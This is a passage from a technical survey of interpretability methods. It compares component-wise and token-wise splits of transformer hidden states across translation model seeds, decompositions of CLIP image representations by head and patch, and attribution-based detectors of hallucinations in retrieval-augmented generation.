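The strength of the correlation also depended heavily on the seed. For the bias part of the component-wise split, the correlation between cosine and BLEU was 0.095 in s1 and 0.413 in s2. These are absolute values, because the researchers did not mind whether a high cosine went with good or bad translations. Correlations of 0.4 in one model and −0.4 in another would therefore look identical, so the real differences between seeds could be larger than the published values suggest.

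The results differed most clearly between the two splits for the target part. The table shows how strongly its cosine correlated with BLEU in two of the six models.

| Model | Target attention (component-wise) | Target tokens (token-wise) |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (Russian) | Second highest of the six | Clearly the lowest |
| Indo-European | Surprisingly low | Second highest of the six |

An analyst using only the component-wise split would conclude that the target side's role changes with quality in s0 but hardly at all in the Indo-European model. Using only the token-wise split, they would conclude the opposite from the same hidden states. Both calculations are correct. The component-wise split measures what target attention wrote, some of which came from the Russian sentence, while the token-wise split measures what the English words supplied, some of which arrived through other blocks.

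Mickus and Vázquez do not work out which of these routes produced the reversal. One could find out by filling in the full table of components and origins, as in the example with single numbers, and following each cell through training. The reversal involves only one Indo-European model, and given how much the Russian seeds differ, a second seed might have ranked differently in either column.

A part can be related to quality even if its correlation with quality is low. Voita and colleagues found that the influence of the source falls in some stages of training and rises in others. If quality improves steadily throughout, it will correlate poorly with source influence over the whole run, even if the rises and falls are completely regular.

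### Single sentences

People usually want an explanation of one particular output, so the researchers repeated the test on 3,000 individual sentences. They picked two random checkpoints for each sentence and correlated the change in COMET with the change in each measure. The correlations were often much lower than for the whole test set, and many could have arisen by chance. In the token-wise split, norm ratios correlated better with COMET than cosines did.

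In a variant of the test, the two checkpoints translated different sentences. Correlations were higher overall but varied widely between models. They were very high almost throughout for s0 and the multilingual model, but often insignificant for the others. The seed again mattered, since s1 and s2 had the same training data as s0.

The weak results lead Mickus and Vázquez to doubt that the splits explain individual translations. Part of the weakness may come from noise in the quality score, which averages out over 19,425 sentences but not within one. Grouping the tokens probably contributes too. A decoder that reads the wrong Russian word can have a source part with the same length and angle as one that reads the right word, so many translation errors would not show up in these measures.

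### Permutation tests on the three seeds

The last experiment directly tested whether the same training produces similar parts. For each part and measure, every model has a curve of values over training. Mickus and Vázquez compared these curves with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two curves along the time axis to align them, then measures the distance between them. Two models that follow the same path at different speeds therefore count as close.

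Six models form 15 pairs, of which three consist of two Russian models. A permutation test then checks whether the distances in these three pairs are smaller than one would expect for three pairs chosen at random. Some of the resulting p-values, the probabilities of so low a result by chance, are:

| Part | Split | Cosine | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attention | Component-wise | 0.367 | 0.002 |
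| Source tokens | Token-wise | 0.503 | 0.222 |
| Target tokens | Token-wise | 0.316 | 0.422 |
| Bias | Token-wise | 0.380 | 0.231 |

Only half of the tests gave the expected result with p < 0.05, and all of those used the component-wise split. No token-wise measure separated the Russian models from the rest. The models s1 and s2 often followed very different paths. Mickus and Vázquez remark that if they had used only the token-wise split, they would have much more firmly rejected the idea that the parts are stable across seeds.

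The component-wise evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.002 suggests. There are 455 ways to choose three pairs out of 15, and 1/455 is about 0.002, so the source-attention result means the three Russian pairs had the three smallest distances. But the 15 distances come from only six models and are not independent. If s0 is unusual, all five of its distances are large. A stricter test would shuffle the models instead of the distances. There are only 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so its p-value could never fall below 0.05. Six models are too few to establish that the component-wise split is more stable.

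A single training run is a poor basis for general claims. If two of three identically trained models can differ as much as models trained on different languages, a difference between one Russian model and one multilingual model is weak evidence about the effect of multilingual training. Similar caution applies to Oh and Schuler's ranking of collocation above syntax, which comes from a single trained copy of OPT. *Position* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on GPT-2 Small, where researchers who find a group of components responsible for some behaviour usually do not know whether that group exists in a model trained from another seed.

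### Later evidence on seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used far more training runs. They trained small GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They matched each attention head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts made the matches worse.

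The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This does not contradict the translation results, because the studies measured different things. Bali and colleagues tested whether two copies of a model agree about which inputs have similar hidden states. Mickus and Vázquez measured the proportions of attention and feed-forward output that make up the hidden states. Two models can differ in these proportions and still agree about which inputs have similar hidden states.

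Some of the variation between Mickus and Vázquez's seeds may have been avoidable. Bali and colleagues got noticeably more consistent heads in the deeper models by adding weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, with almost no increase in prediction error. Mickus and Vázquez list no weight decay among their training settings.

*PolyPythias* (2025) examines task performance, intermediate representations and the course of training across ten runs at each of five model sizes. It concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. None of this work splits hidden states by both component and token, so it does not show whether one split is more stable than the other.

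### Grouped tokens, simple measures and small models

Mickus and Vázquez say that their token-wise split does not separate individual tokens. It can measure how much of a hidden state came from the Russian sentence as a whole, but not whether "dog" came from the Russian word for dog. The study therefore tests a coarse version of the method, and single-token scores such as ΔLP might be more or less stable.

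Length and angle are also coarse measures. They ignore what a part contains, and a long part may lie in directions that have no effect on the next word. Mickus and Vázquez accept that the splits might be informative in more complicated ways that these two measures miss. They also did not test faithfulness by removing a part and running the model again. They showed that lengths and angles vary between seeds, but each split could still be a correct account of its own model.

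Six-layer decoders trained for three days are small by current standards, and many people now translate with general language models, which have no separate encoder. The prompt holds the source text, any example translations and the translation so far, and the same attention heads attend to all of it, so a component-wise split no longer separates source attention from target attention. A token-wise split can still group the prompt's tokens into source and target.

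Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, grouped token contributions by part of the prompt. They applied ALTI to Llama 2 and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation, both with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five example translations. The source side of an example contributed more than its translation, and earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models without training on paired translations, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of cases. Tower relied less on the examples, but a version trained further on unpaired text behaved much like Llama 2. This suggests that training on paired translations reduced the reliance on examples.

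Grouped shares may also reveal gross failures in single sentences, even if they do not track small differences in quality. In one faulty output, Tower had copied the translation from the first example, and the text it was supposed to translate had contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source side. But Zaranis and colleagues found this case by inspecting outputs. Before using low source shares to detect failures, one would need to know how often good translations have equally low shares.

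*Translation Heads* (2026) focuses on components, looking for attention heads that drive translation in language models and steering the models to check the findings. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of both splits on the same translation models, let alone with enough seeds to tell which split is more stable. The calculation is no longer much of an obstacle, since the procedure in *DePass* can carry either split through a language model's layers.

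## Image representations split by attention head and image patch

Mickus and Vázquez calculated the two splits separately, but in an image model, a single sum can have one part for every combination of attention head and position. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used such a sum to describe what individual heads respond to and to map which regions of a picture support a description. The map divides the result by source position, so it is not a token-wise split, although it looks like one.

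CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Its developers trained it on images with captions, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowering it for mismatched pairs. To classify a photo, users encode sentences such as "An image of a dog" and choose the sentence whose vector is most similar to the photo's. This needs no further training and is called zero-shot classification.

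The image encoder is a transformer whose input tokens are square patches of the image. It has one extra position, the class token, which starts as a learned vector that doesn't depend on the image. Every position can attend to every other. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ turns the hidden state at the class token into the image's vector. Gandelsman and colleagues studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP: ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14. The number in each name is the width of a patch in pixels.

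### The sum over layers, heads and positions

Let the class token be position 0 and the patches positions 1 to $N$. Multiplying the component-wise split of the final hidden state by $P$ gives the image's vector:

$$M(I) = P x_0^0 + \sum_{l,h} P A_0^{l,h} + \sum_l P F_0^l$$

Each head's output is already a weighted sum over source positions, so the middle term becomes a triple sum:

$$\sum_{l,h} P A_0^{l,h} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{j=0}^{N} c_{j,l,h}, \qquad c_{j,l,h} = a_{0j}^{l,h}\, P\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, \hat{x}_j^{\,l-1}$$

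Each $c_{j,l,h}$ is a vector in the space that images and text share. Its dot product with a sentence's vector measures how far the information that head $h$ in layer $l$ read from position $j$ moved the image's representation toward that sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues freeze the scale of the final normalisation and spread the leftover constant evenly over all the terms.

One can add up the terms in two ways:

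$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{j} c_{j,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{position}}^{\,j} = \sum_{l,h} c_{j,l,h}$$

Summing over positions gives each head's direct contribution. Summing over layers and heads gives one vector per position, and the dot products of these vectors with a sentence's embedding form a map of the image.

### The last four attention layers

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent. For the last column, they also replaced the contribution of the class token's position through attention with its average.

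| Model | Unchanged | Feed-forward terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Averaging the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but averaging the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Most of the direct effect therefore comes from the last four attention layers, which have a total of 64 heads in ViT-L.

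The test measures only direct effects, so the feed-forward blocks may still be important. Averaging also preserves whatever a block adds to every image, so a feed-forward part could be as large as BERT's and still seem negligible. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) instead set all terms except those from the attention heads to zero. OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy on ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ from ImageNet, but a constant vector can affect accuracy because it favours some classes over others for every image.

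The effect of the feed-forward blocks through later heads turned out to be large. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced it for single neurons. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_j$ at position $j$ and output vector $w$, its contribution through later attention heads is

$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} p_j\, a_{0j}^{l',h}\, P\, W_O^{l',h} W_V^{l',h}\, w$$

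In a ViT-B-32 model, replacing these contributions with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. When the neurons' activations were averaged instead and the rest of the network could respond, accuracy was 52.3%, which the researchers attribute to later components compensating. The first figure is therefore not an estimate of the model's accuracy without these neurons. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so most neurons matter only for particular kinds of image.

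### Describing heads in words

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "A photo of food". For each head, TextSpan computes $c_{\text{head}}$ for many images and finds the description whose direction captures the most variation in these vectors. It then removes that direction from the head's vectors and from the remaining descriptions' vectors and repeats the search, so each new description captures variation that the earlier ones don't.

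Some results for ViT-L, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23, are:

| Layer | Head | Top three descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 | Photos from the Arizona desert, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro | Place |
| 22 | 1 | A semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval | Shape |
| 22 | 11 | Charcoal gray, sepia, a white backdrop | Colour |
| 23 | 10 | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 | Counting |
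| 20 | 10 | A bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways" | Unclear |

As a check, the researchers replaced the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. This small drop is weak evidence for the descriptions, because each head's output in ViT-L passes through a matrix of rank 64, so 60 independent directions cover nearly all of it, whatever their labels. The ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions at every number of descriptions tested, from 10 to 60, which is better evidence.

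The labels also depend on the pool of sentences, because a head that responds to something missing from the pool gets the nearest available description. After seeing early results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. They acknowledge that the pool limits the labels, and add that some heads may have a clear role only in combination with others.

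Basile and colleagues compared TextSpan's labels with descriptions of each head's first principal component, the single direction along which its output varies most. The two were nearly the same for the letter-reading head 8 in layer 22, but differed considerably for some other heads, so one direction does not always capture a head's role.

They also tested whether a head's role depends on the images used to identify it. They computed every head's principal components on 14 datasets and compared them with those from ImageNet. The early heads had almost the same components in every dataset, whereas in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. The counting head (layer 23, head 10) stood out on two digit datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of house numbers. This supports its label, which was chosen without using either dataset.

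Components have less distinct roles in some other image models. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the component-wise split for several other architectures and learned a linear map from each component's output to CLIP's space, so that text could describe the output. Many components encoded the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In two larger models, Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any feature, though groups of components did. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore scored every component for every feature instead of giving each component one label.

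### Removing heads that respond to the background

If the labels are right, removing the heads that carry a misleading cue should remove the cue. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to mistake a land bird on water for a water bird, and vice versa. The researchers used the head descriptions to pick out the heads that seemed to respond to location, then averaged their direct contributions. As a control, they averaged ten random heads in five trials and kept the best result.

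| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, random heads | Worst group, location heads | All images, before | All images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. In ViT-L, accuracy on land birds over water rose by 25 points, while accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings hardly changed. But the best random trial gained 10 points, so some of the improvement may not depend on choosing the right heads. ViT-H benefited less. Its accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on water birds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Evidently, some of what the location heads contributed had helped ViT-H recognise water birds.

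Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on a cleaned version of Waterbirds and chose the components automatically. They averaged the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, a model trained without labels. Even DINOv2, which started at 96.7%, improved by about one point.

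Removing heads can also improve ordinary classification. Basile and colleagues kept only 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP-L and set everything else to zero. When they chose the heads by their accuracy on labelled examples, average accuracy over ten datasets was 73%, compared with 70% for the full model and 33% for random heads. Accuracy rose most on handwritten digits, from 54% to 85%, but fell from 74% to 71% on a dataset of scenes. Chang and colleagues similarly found that the best single component of a language model often outperformed the full model.

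ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, adjusts the parts more finely. It learns one weight for each principal component of each part $U$:

$$U' = \Phi^{-1}\, \text{diag}(\lambda)\, \Phi\, (U - \mu)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the part to its principal components, $\mu$ is its mean, and $\lambda$ holds the learned weights. OpenCLIP-L averaged 91% on the ten datasets with a version that adjusts only the heads. A trained linear map of the finished image vector did equally well but used 590,000 parameters instead of 13,200.

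On photographs of house numbers, however, the version of ResiDual for heads reached 85% accuracy, while the linear map reached 75%. After the parts are summed, a linear map cannot treat the same direction differently depending on which head produced it. Splitting by component therefore gives access to information that is hard to recover from the summed vector. But ResiDual learns its weights from labelled images, so its accuracy does not show that CLIP itself uses this information.

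Later studies removed heads from the running network, which also changes the input to later layers. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from a CLIP model with 144 heads improved image retrieval by up to 1.2%. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) extended the search for specialised heads to models that generate text. They flipped the sign of eight heads in Mistral-7B, under 1% of the total, that seemed to produce country names. The model got noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country and declined more slowly on other questions. Flipping random heads had no significant effect.

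### Segmentation maps from position sums

The other sum gives a map of scores over image positions, where the score of position $j$ for a sentence with vector $M(t)$ is $c_{\text{position}}^{\,j} \cdot M(t)$. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, which removes whatever a position adds to every class, then applied a threshold to separate object from background. They compared the results with object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet photographs.

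| Method | Pixels correct (%) | Overlap (mean IoU, %) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over layers and heads | 75.2 | 54.5 | 81.6 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 69.2 | 47.5 | 78.3 |
| GradCAM | 70.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 | 76.1 |
| Attention rollout | 60.6 | 40.6 | 74.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 52.8 | 33.6 | 54.4 |

Mean IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. The new maps scored highest on all three measures without any training for segmentation.

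One can also split an image's representation by both head and patch. In a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a head associated with places moved the image's representation toward "Photo taken in Paris, France". The patches on the tower produced this shift, which helps confirm the head's label.

The comparison shows that the maps are useful for finding objects, but it doesn't test whether they faithfully explain CLIP's answers. The Waterbirds results show that CLIP sometimes relies on the background, and in those cases a faithful map should highlight the background and score poorly. Testing faithfulness would require masking the highlighted patches and running the encoder again.

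A similar split works for CLIP models that use a ResNet, an older type of image network, but only at the end of the network. A ResNet applies ReLU after each addition, so the outputs of early layers do not simply add up in the result. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) therefore split the final attention step by neuron, head and position. Keeping the most important 20% of neuron-head pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 5%.

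### Source positions are not input patches

The index $j$ in the triple sum is a source position. Nearly all the direct effect comes from the last four layers, and by then each position has received information from the others many times. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the tokens in their equivalent sum belong to a component's input, "not the input image".

A map of scores by patch can be misleading. Suppose only the dog patch in an image contains evidence for "dog", with a value of 4. In an early layer, attention copies from the dog's position to the position of a neighbouring grass patch with a weight of 0.5, which adds 2 there. A late head then copies from both positions to the class token, with a weight of 0.25 on the dog's position and 0.75 on the grass's. This adds 1 from the dog's position and 1.5 from the grass's, so the map gives the grass 60% of the score, although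 all of the evidence came from the dog patch.

A real token-wise split would divide the vector at each source position among the original patches $k$, using the frozen recursion from earlier sections, and then add over source positions:

$$c_{\text{patch}}^{\,k} = \sum_{l,h}\sum_{j} a_{0j}^{l,h}\, P\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, \hat{x}_{j,k}^{\,l-1}$$

In the example, this gives the dog patch 2.5 and the grass 0. The good segmentation scores suggest that positions in late layers still mostly hold information about their own part of the image, but the scores do not show how much information came from other parts.

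The mixing is extreme at some positions. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studied positions whose vectors become exceptionally long, usually on uniform background. In DINOv2, a linear classifier given only one of these vectors identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one given the class token. Even an ordinary vector from the centre of the image gave 73.3%, far more than would be plausible from a patch 14 pixels wide by itself.

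OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 also has such positions, and they attract much of the class token's attention. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer seem to create them, and by editing such neurons, Jiang and colleagues could move the long vectors to any position. Moving them to an extra position outside the image raised the overlap between OpenCLIP's last-layer attention maps and the true objects from 34.7% to 40.0%, though the share of correct pixels fell slightly. Position sums use the same attention weights, so they may also attribute information about the whole image to empty background.

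Researchers disagree about what the long vectors contain. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises evidence that they lose local detail and hold information about the whole image, while *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) finds that they hold mainly background structure and texture.

A map also depends on how one reads the vectors. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) treated the hidden state at each patch position as if it were the class token and compared it with the name of the object. In OpenCLIP models of the three sizes that Gandelsman and colleagues used, the object scored higher than the background in only 2 to 4% of images, compared with over 90% for most ordinary image classifiers.

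This is compatible with the segmentation results because the two maps measure different things. Position sums include the value and output matrices, which can reverse a vector's sign before it reaches the class token. Schaffer and colleagues built a small model in which two settings of the value matrix give exactly the same answers, but the object's patches score above the background with one setting and below it with the other. A position sum measures what the class token received, so it could find the object in both cases.

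*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents the Hindered Transformer, a network designed so that each position keeps corresponding to its original patch. Patches never attend to one another. The class token attends to them but skips the feed-forward blocks, so its final vector is a sum over layers and original patches. The larger version reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for DeiT3-B, a standard transformer. Reaching 75.0% required averaging neighbouring patches in blocks of four, which makes the map coarser. Without this step, accuracy was 71.5%. As in other splits that treat attention weights as fixed, a patch that mainly changes those weights is still assigned only a small contribution.

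## Tracing unsupported answers to documents or to network components

Gandelsman and colleagues split the output of CLIP's attention heads by image position but kept each feed-forward block's output whole. Some methods for detecting unsupported statements by language models mix tokens and components in a similar way, which makes their results harder to interpret.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Even when the passages are correct, the model sometimes adds claims that they do not contain. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination even if it is true.

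Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. A user asks how to use sesame seeds, and one of three passages mentions that you can make your own sesame milk. The model answers that you make it "by grinding the seeds into a fine powder" and adding a liquid such as water, and cites passage 2. None of the passages explains how to make sesame milk, though the answer may well be right.

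### Stored knowledge against retrieved text

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) attributes unsupported answers to an imbalance between components. In this account, attention heads bring in information from the retrieved passages, while feed-forward blocks in later layers add knowledge stored during training. Hallucinations occur when the stored knowledge outweighs the retrieved text.

They measure the two influences with separate scores. For a head $h$ in layer $l$, let $T$ be the tenth of the document tokens with the highest attention weights. The context score of the head and the knowledge score of the layer's feed-forward block are

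$$E^{l,h} = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} x_j^L,\; x_i^L\Big), \qquad K^l = \text{JSD}\big(q(u_i^l),\, q(x_i^l)\big)$$

Here $q$ turns a hidden state into word probabilities by applying the model's output step early. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so $K^l$ is high when a feed-forward block changes the prediction a lot.

Neither score is part of the hidden state. The context score compares final-layer vectors, although a head in layer $l$ takes the previous layer's vectors as input. It measures how similar the attended text is to the new token, and this similarity is only loosely related to the head's output. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are proxies and may be inexact.

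In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in supported answers than in hallucinated ones, and later feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores in the hallucinated ones. The researchers found that attention had reached the right passage in 77.5% of the hallucinated cases they examined, so they suspect that the model mostly loses the information afterwards.

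Sun and colleagues also tested whether changing these components affects the answers. In one test, they replaced the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text with random noise. In another, they multiplied the outputs of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Each change made supported answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same change to neighbouring components. This suggests that the chosen components matter for supported answers, but a tenfold increase is far outside the model's normal range. A more relevant experiment strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks whenever the detection scores indicated a hallucination. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. Since the experiment changed both kinds of component together, it doesn't show how much the feed-forward blocks contributed.

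The detector adds up the knowledge scores of selected blocks and subtracts the context scores of selected heads. Its accuracy depends mostly on the context scores. On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked hallucinations, the context scores alone gave AUCs of 0.723, 0.804 and 0.734 for three Llama models. (AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random supported one.) Adding the knowledge scores raised these AUCs by only 0.009 to 0.019. In a second version, which compares longer chunks of text, the knowledge scores added 0.04 to 0.10.

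### Seven sources for one probability

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TPA* that two sources are too few. Their method divides the probability of each output token $w$ among seven sources: the question, the documents, the model's earlier output, the current token, the feed-forward blocks, the final normalisation and the initial embedding.

The method starts by reading a probability directly from a hidden state, without the final normalisation:

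$$\Phi(x) = \text{softmax}(W_U x)_w$$

A block's contribution is the change in this probability when the block adds its output:

$$\Delta P_{\text{att}}^l = \Phi(u^l) - \Phi(x^{l-1}), \qquad \Delta P_{\text{ff}}^l = \Phi(x^l) - \Phi(u^l)$$

The initial embedding gets $\Phi(x^0)$, and the final normalisation gets whatever separates the last reading from the model's actual output, $\Delta P_{\text{norm}} = P(w) - \Phi(x^L)$. All the intermediate readings cancel in the sum, so

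$$P(w) = \Phi(x^0) + \sum_l \big(\Delta P_{\text{att}}^l + \Delta P_{\text{ff}}^l\big) + \Delta P_{\text{norm}}$$

The attention share then goes to heads, and from heads to groups of tokens. With $z_h$ for head $h$'s direct contribution to the logit of $w$, leaving out the final normalisation, and $S$ for the positions of the question, the documents, the earlier output or the current token,

$$\Delta P_h^l = \Delta P_{\text{att}}^l\, \frac{\exp(z_h)}{\sum_m \exp(z_m)}, \qquad \Delta P_S^l = \sum_h \Delta P_h^l \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}^{l,h}$$

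Lu and colleagues prove that the seven shares add up to the token's probability. But the readings would cancel with any function in place of $\Phi$, so the exact total is not evidence that the shares are right.

A small example shows how much the split depends on $\Phi$. Suppose two candidate words have equal logits at the embedding. Attention and then a feed-forward block each raise the first word's raw logit by 0.5, and normalisation multiplies all logits by 4. The table shows the first word's probability split by component, with and without normalisation in the readings.

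| Source | Readings without normalisation | Readings with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Final normalisation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The final normalisation counts as a source only because Lu and colleagues leave it out of the earlier readings. Sun and colleagues include it in theirs, which would always make its share zero. The right-hand column also depends on the order of the blocks. Attention and the feed-forward block contribute equally to the logit, but attention gets nearly four times as much of the probability because it acts first, when the probability is further below 1.

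### Grouping by part of speech

A large feed-forward share is normal for a word like "the" but may be suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore label every word in the answer with one of 18 parts of speech and average each of the seven shares for each part of speech. Five decision-tree classifiers then use the resulting 126 numbers to predict whether the answer contains a hallucination.

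Averaging over all words instead of within each part of speech lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 on RAGTruth and by 0.08 to 0.22 on a smaller dataset, Dolly. Part of the benefit of grouping by part of speech may come from information unrelated to sources. A part of speech that is missing from an answer gets zeros, so the classifiers also receive information about the answer's grammar. The shares add up to the token's probability, so the model's average probability for nouns, numerals and so on can also be computed from the 126 numbers. Comparison with a classifier that used only these 18 averages would show how much the division into sources adds.

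The next table gives AUCs for TPA and three earlier detectors. TSV adds a learned vector to the hidden states to separate truthful from hallucinated answers, and NoVo uses the lengths of the output vectors from selected attention heads. The ReDeEP figures are for the version that compares chunks of text.

| Dataset and model | ReDeEP | TSV | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.661 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
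| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | – | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.824 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.795 | 0.745 | 0.642 | 0.713 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.842 | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.816 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.761 |

TPA has the highest AUC for four of the five models on RAGTruth, and the highest F1 for all five. The ReDeEP figures above for Dolly come from Sun and colleagues. Lu and colleagues report much lower ones (0.514, 0.584 and 0.365), but they seem to have copied the wrong column, since these figures match or nearly match the correlation coefficients in the ReDeEP paper. With the correct values, ReDeEP has a higher AUC than TPA for both Llama 2 models, though TPA still has the higher F1 for Llama-2-13B. Dolly contains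 only 100 answers per model, so none of these differences is very reliable. For Qwen3-8B, another language model produced the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a test set.

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) describe earlier detectors based on internal representations as having limited accuracy. TPA is better than most of them, but its AUC of 0.787 means that, given one supported and one hallucinated answer, it picks the wrong one as the hallucination about a fifth of the time. It is also slow, taking about 20 seconds per answer to extract the features on one A100 graphics processor, although processing all tokens at once would be faster.

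### Documents that act through feed-forward blocks

TPA's list includes both components and groups of tokens. In the two-token network's table of components and tokens, this would mean splitting the attention row by token and giving only the totals for the other rows.

Suppose the word "powder" in the sesame answer has a logit of 6, made up as follows.

| Component | Question | Documents | Earlier output | Total |
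|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

For these logits, a mixed list would assign 1 to the documents, 1 to the earlier output and 4 to the feed-forward blocks. The documents would then appear to supply a sixth of the logit, but a token-wise split gives them two thirds. The mixed list would be the same if the question, rather than the documents, had triggered the 3 units. It therefore cannot distinguish a feed-forward block that processes retrieved text from one that adds a stored fact in response to the question.

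Dividing the attention share by attention weight brings further problems. A head can attend strongly to a passage while pushing the prediction away from it, as Chang and colleagues found with labelled examples. A head that lowers the word's logit still gets a positive part of the layer's share whenever the layer as a whole raises the probability. The hidden states that heads read from also mix information from different positions. Once the model has written "sesame milk", the hidden states at those words may hold information from passage 1, but TPA assigns the attention they receive to the earlier output or the current token.

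Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever the text contains. TPA counts this token as part of the question, so a large share attributed to the question may have little to do with what the user asked. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measures attention to the first token separately.

A full token-wise split would remove the ambiguity about the feed-forward blocks, but its document share would still not measure whether the documents support the answer. For example, the words "sesame milk" in passage 1 may activate neurons trained on recipes. If so, the passage prompted the recipe, but the model's weights supplied it. The token-wise split would then correctly attribute the recipe to the documents, even though they don't support it, and the component-wise split would correctly attribute it to the feed-forward blocks.

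*RAGognizer* (2026) draws a related distinction between answers that rest on the retrieved text, on stored knowledge or on both. When an answer rests on both, the two sources can agree or conflict. The paper's experiments separate them by using only recent information, which the model is unlikely to have stored.

### A graph of text fragments

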